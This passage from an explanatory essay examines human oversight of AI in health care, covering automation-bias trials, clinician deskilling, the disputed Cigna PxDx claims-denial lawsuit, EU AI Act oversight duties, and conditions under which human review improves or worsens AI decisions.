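Some requirements are never written as formulas. DeYoung and colleagues left out provisions that do not regulate particular disclosures, including one about organisations that know a recipient has been breaking a data use agreement. They state this openly, but a hospital manager who sees only the verdict "complies" may assume it covers the whole law. The verdict should therefore list the provisions the software did not check.

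It is better to keep such a requirement and specify who will judge it, on what evidence and how often. For example, the specification could keep "Staff treat patients with dignity" and have a senior nurse report twice a year on whether the ward meets it, based on interviews with patients and unannounced visits.

### More referrals than reviewers can handle

The opposite mistake is to refer so many cases that nobody can consider them properly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital group makes 5,000 disclosures a day, a proper review takes 15 minutes, and each reviewer has six hours a day for reviews.

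| Share of disclosures the software settles | Referrals a day | Reviewers needed | Time per case with only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 42 | 22 seconds |
| 95% | 250 | 11 | 86 seconds |
| 99% | 50 | 3 | 7 minutes |

A reviewer with 22 seconds can do little more than click "approve". The log would still contain a named person's decision for every case, and a proof that each disclosure had an approval would still hold. Raising the share of cases decided automatically from 95% to 99% would cut the reviewers' work by four-fifths, but it would do more harm than good if designers did it by treating doubtful cases as clear.

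A hospital that reviews cases after the event can check a sample of them. Datta and colleagues describe a second algorithm that learns from past audits how often to inspect each kind of case, given the budget and the losses that violations cause. But a rare kind of violation may go unnoticed for a long time.

Another option is to reuse an auditor's decisions. Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang (2021) describe a method in *Automating Audit with Policy Inference* in which software applies a rule to later cases once an auditor has approved it. They tested the method on synthetic medical records. It seems well suited to repeated questions, such as whether a clinic's messages to its usual laboratory are for treatment. It would be a poor way to judge whether patients agree freely, because Dr Osei's conclusion about one woman and her mother is almost no help in judging the next family.

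Reviewers can't check only a sample of consents to join a study either, because each patient needs a decision before data collection begins. But few people leave a monitoring study and then ask to return, so staff can spend an hour with each person who does.

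## How well human oversight works in health care

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, question, override or stop an AI system. Even a long review achieves little if the reviewer accepts whatever the software suggests. Whether an arrangement works depends on its purpose, and people defend oversight for at least three reasons.

### Why keep people involved

Suppose a program finds that an 80-year-old man meets every criterion for going home after a hip operation. The rules don't mention his wife, but a nurse knows that she was going to look after him and went into hospital herself last night, so the nurse stops the discharge. Afterwards the nurse and her colleagues can revise the rules, perhaps by adding a question about who is at home. If the hospital had sent the man home and he had fallen, somebody would also have had to answer to him for the decision.

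More accurate AI would weaken the first of these reasons, that staff notice what the AI misses. A better system might ask the man, "Who will cook your meals?", or find his wife's admission in the hospital's records. Staff will still learn things at the bedside that nobody enters in a computer, but AI can come to miss less, and trials can measure how much it still misses.

Better AI would only partly weaken the case for letting people revise the rules. Software already finds conflicts between rules, and a language model could draft a fix. But a new rule often shifts a burden from one group of patients to another, as the new kidney formula did, and better predictions do not settle who should bear it.

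Even if an AI system is right about 999 patients in 1,000, someone still owes the other patient an explanation and, where possible, a remedy. Meeting that duty need not involve a person checking every case. A hospital answers for its blood analysers although nobody repeats each test by hand, and it could answer for an AI system in the same way, through a named doctor who hears complaints and can reverse decisions. The argument for having a person check every case therefore rests mainly on whether people would notice the system's errors, and the evidence on that is mixed.

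### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. Researchers test for it by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

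| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so it does not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. The invented product was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, and a hospital would probably notice a product that was wrong so often.

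A larger experiment tested whether an AI system does less harm if it withholds uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomised 259 clinicians making treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure to either an AI system that always gave an answer (125 clinicians) or one that could abstain (134). With inaccurate advice, clinicians chose the right treatment 50% of the time, significantly less often than when they worked alone. With the system that could abstain, they did so 55% of the time, still slightly below their unaided accuracy.

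When the system gave no answer, the kind of mistake clinicians made also changed. They were more likely to leave a patient who needed treatment untreated, although this did not hold for those with experience of AI. This matters for any program that returns "needs judgement" and refers the case to a person, because some reviewers may take the missing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong. The referral should therefore state which question is open.

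Two 2026 studies of pathologists found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, AI advice generally improved performance, but wrong advice led pathologists to reverse correct first assessments at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it appeared to make their consequences more severe. More experienced pathologists relied less on the system.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and a pathologist went from a correct diagnosis to the AI's incorrect one in only 12 of those. Overall, more diagnoses improved with AI than worsened.

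This result is encouraging about that system, but it is weaker evidence that pathologists resist bad advice, since harm was rare mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. In 81 of the 120 readings, the pathologist had been wrong without the AI and gave the AI's wrong answer with it. A correct diagnosis was therefore at risk in at most 39 readings, and in 12 of those, or at least 31%, the pathologist switched to the AI's mistake. Some would have changed their diagnosis on a second reading even without the AI.

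Explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations can even increase trust in a wrong recommendation. A highlighted patch on an X-ray, for example, shows which area influenced the model's output, but not whether the output is correct.

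The evidence on training is thinner. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites research suggesting that wrong advice from a language model can sway even medically trained people who understand AI. Training therefore doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice, though those without it might do worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models if they are also trained in AI.

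Bad advice can do similar damage whether it comes from a person or from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Replacing the software with a second doctor would not by itself make the first doctor more critical of the advice.

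Real clinics may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's text. But this comparison does not show how doctors reacted when the chatbot was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a result from mammography applies to its consent reviews.

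### Skill after routine use of AI

A reviewer can correct a system only if she could do the task herself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors who regularly use AI become worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

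The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

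As The Hospitalist reports, Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News* that they had expected at most a small effect. They found the fall especially notable because every doctor in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They think it reflects a real change in behaviour. For instance, doctors who expect a program to mark suspicious tissue might search less actively.

The study's design cannot establish that AI caused the fall. Nobody randomised the doctors or the patients, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. If the centres became busier, or tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the rate without AI would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not. The Decoder also notes that the study involved a single AI system and only very experienced doctors. The study therefore doesn't show what happens to trainees,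 who may never acquire the skill.

The study also did not test whether doctors became worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. But the result is a reason to be cautious about any plan that relies on clinicians to take over when a system fails, especially if they rarely practise without it.

### A dispute over 1.2 seconds

Cigna, a US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to find claims in which the diagnosis code or other details do not meet Cigna's coverage criteria for the procedure. This is much like the formal checks discussed earlier. The program can compare codes exactly, but whether a test was medically necessary can depend on facts about the patient that no code contains.

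In 2023, people with Cigna insurance sued the company, alleging that its doctors used PxDx to reject claims in batches without opening patients' files. They say the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna disputes this. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that PxDx was designed to speed up approvals. Cigna says the system sends claims that do not meet the criteria to medical directors, who look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It adds that the directors can reverse a denial on appeal if they receive evidence that the service was necessary.

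In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. At that stage, a court generally assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The judge rejected the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found, on evidence the plaintiffs did not rebut, that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, so those three could not challenge its use.

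Two other claims survived for some of the plaintiffs. Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide on medical necessity, and it argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the algorithm. The judge held that the plan's wording clearly rules out letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

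That ruling was about what the promise means. The court has not found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, or that they failed to review claims properly. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties were still asking for more time in August 2026, and the court had not yet considered whether the case could proceed on behalf of everyone affected.

The dispute also shows what a proof about approvals would miss. Suppose an insurer verified this property of its software:

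G( Denied(c) → SignedByDoctor(c) )

The property would hold for every claim *c* under Cigna's version of events, and it could also hold under the plaintiffs' version. Cigna and the plaintiffs disagree about what the doctor did before signing.

### What the law requires

Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must be competent to evaluate the clinical issues. An amendment in force since January 2025 adds that an algorithm must not replace the professional's decision. These rules specify who must decide but set no minimum time for a review.

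Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals mainly with how developers must design high-risk AI systems. People must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The developer can build them into the system, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

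The article then lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

A further rule requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but it has little bearing on ordinary care.

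The item on automation bias looks weak given the trial results, because knowing about a bias does not reliably prevent it. Article 26, a separate provision, does more to make oversight effective by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An inspector can check whether a manual warns about automation bias, but must use judgement to decide whether a nurse with 60 patients has enough "support".

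These duties do not apply yet because the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems under Annex III, such as those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. For high-risk AI in medical devices, Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the date as 2 August 2028. It also reports that an earlier proposal would have moved medical devices to another part of the Act, but that the final text kept them under the high-risk requirements.

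Even then, Article 14 may not apply in full to every device. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Omnibus also softened a general duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

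### When a reviewer makes things worse

People are inconsistent and biased too. Clinicians often disagree about the same case, as the studies of raters showed, and they usually don't record why they favoured one patient over another. If an AI system makes better decisions than the person reviewing them, requiring the reviewer's approval may add mistakes.

Trials of diagnosis support this objection. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model missed most of the advantage it could have given them.

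Later trials had results more favourable to doctors but did not overturn the earlier findings. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but doctors with AI again did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

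Simple arithmetic explains why review can become harmful as AI improves. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of the AI's right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 100 errors and adds 16. If a better AI is wrong in 20, she corrects 10 and adds about 20, so patients would be better off without her review. But this calculation counts all errors equally. If a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan, a hospital could let her order further tests but not cancel those the AI recommends.

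A reviewer may also take the blame for mistakes she had no real chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Clinicians whose patients receive calls from Dora, the telephone agent described earlier, could be in that position. Misplaced blame also harms patients, because a complaint against one doctor can leave the faulty rule or model in place.

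The objection is enough to reject a blanket requirement that someone approve every output. For a task with a checkable answer, a hospital should test whether adding a reviewer improves on the AI alone, and drop routine approval if it does not. But the diagnostic trials gave everyone the same written cases, with the relevant facts already collected, so they could not measure the benefit of a nurse knowing that a patient's wife was in hospital. The trials also relied on reference answers for scoring, and no such answers exist for a question such as whether a patient agreed freely.

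The objection also does not count against having people revise the rules or be accountable to patients. Fewer routine approvals could leave staff more time for both.

### When review adds something

A reviewer needs enough time to open the record and disagree, but time alone may not help, because the reviewer can use it to find reasons to agree. *What's the Difference?* cites a study in which pathologists became more attached to a wrong estimate when the AI agreed with it, and time pressure weakened this effect.

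She also needs information that the software did not have. If she sees only the procedure code, the diagnosis code and the policy, she will usually either reach the same answer as a program that compares them or reach a different one by mistake. Speaking to the patient or reading the full notes can help her notice what the rules omit. Output that is easy to check also helps, because people tend to defer more when checking is difficult. Recording her own view before she sees the AI's lets the hospital count how often she switches and check whether she was right to, but it does not prevent automation bias, as the pathologists who abandoned correct assessments show.

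Staff need to be able to override a program in practice as well as on paper. In a separate lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the estimates of a program called nH Predict. The program predicts how long patients will need care after leaving hospital (Medscape, *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*). The company denies that it uses the program to decide coverage, and the court has not settled the question. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota did, however, require UnitedHealth to hand over documents about performance reviews, pay and discipline for the staff who recommend post-hospital care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). Those documents may be better evidence of how free staff are to disagree with the program than a policy stating that doctors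 have the final word.

Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. Appeals can tell them, but the UnitedHealth plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that is right, reviewers almost never learn that a denial they approved was wrong. A hospital can also insert old cases with known answers and deliberately wrong AI advice into a reviewer's work, then tell her which ones she missed. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. Occasional sessions without AI would show whether the reviewer is maintaining her own skill.

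Planted cases work less well for consent, because it is seldom known whether someone agreed freely. The hospital could instead have somebody outside the clinical team ask patients a few weeks later whether they had felt able to refuse. A bad experience may change how a patient remembers the conversation, but if several patients of the same reviewer say they had not felt able to refuse, the hospital should look at how that reviewer conducts those conversations.
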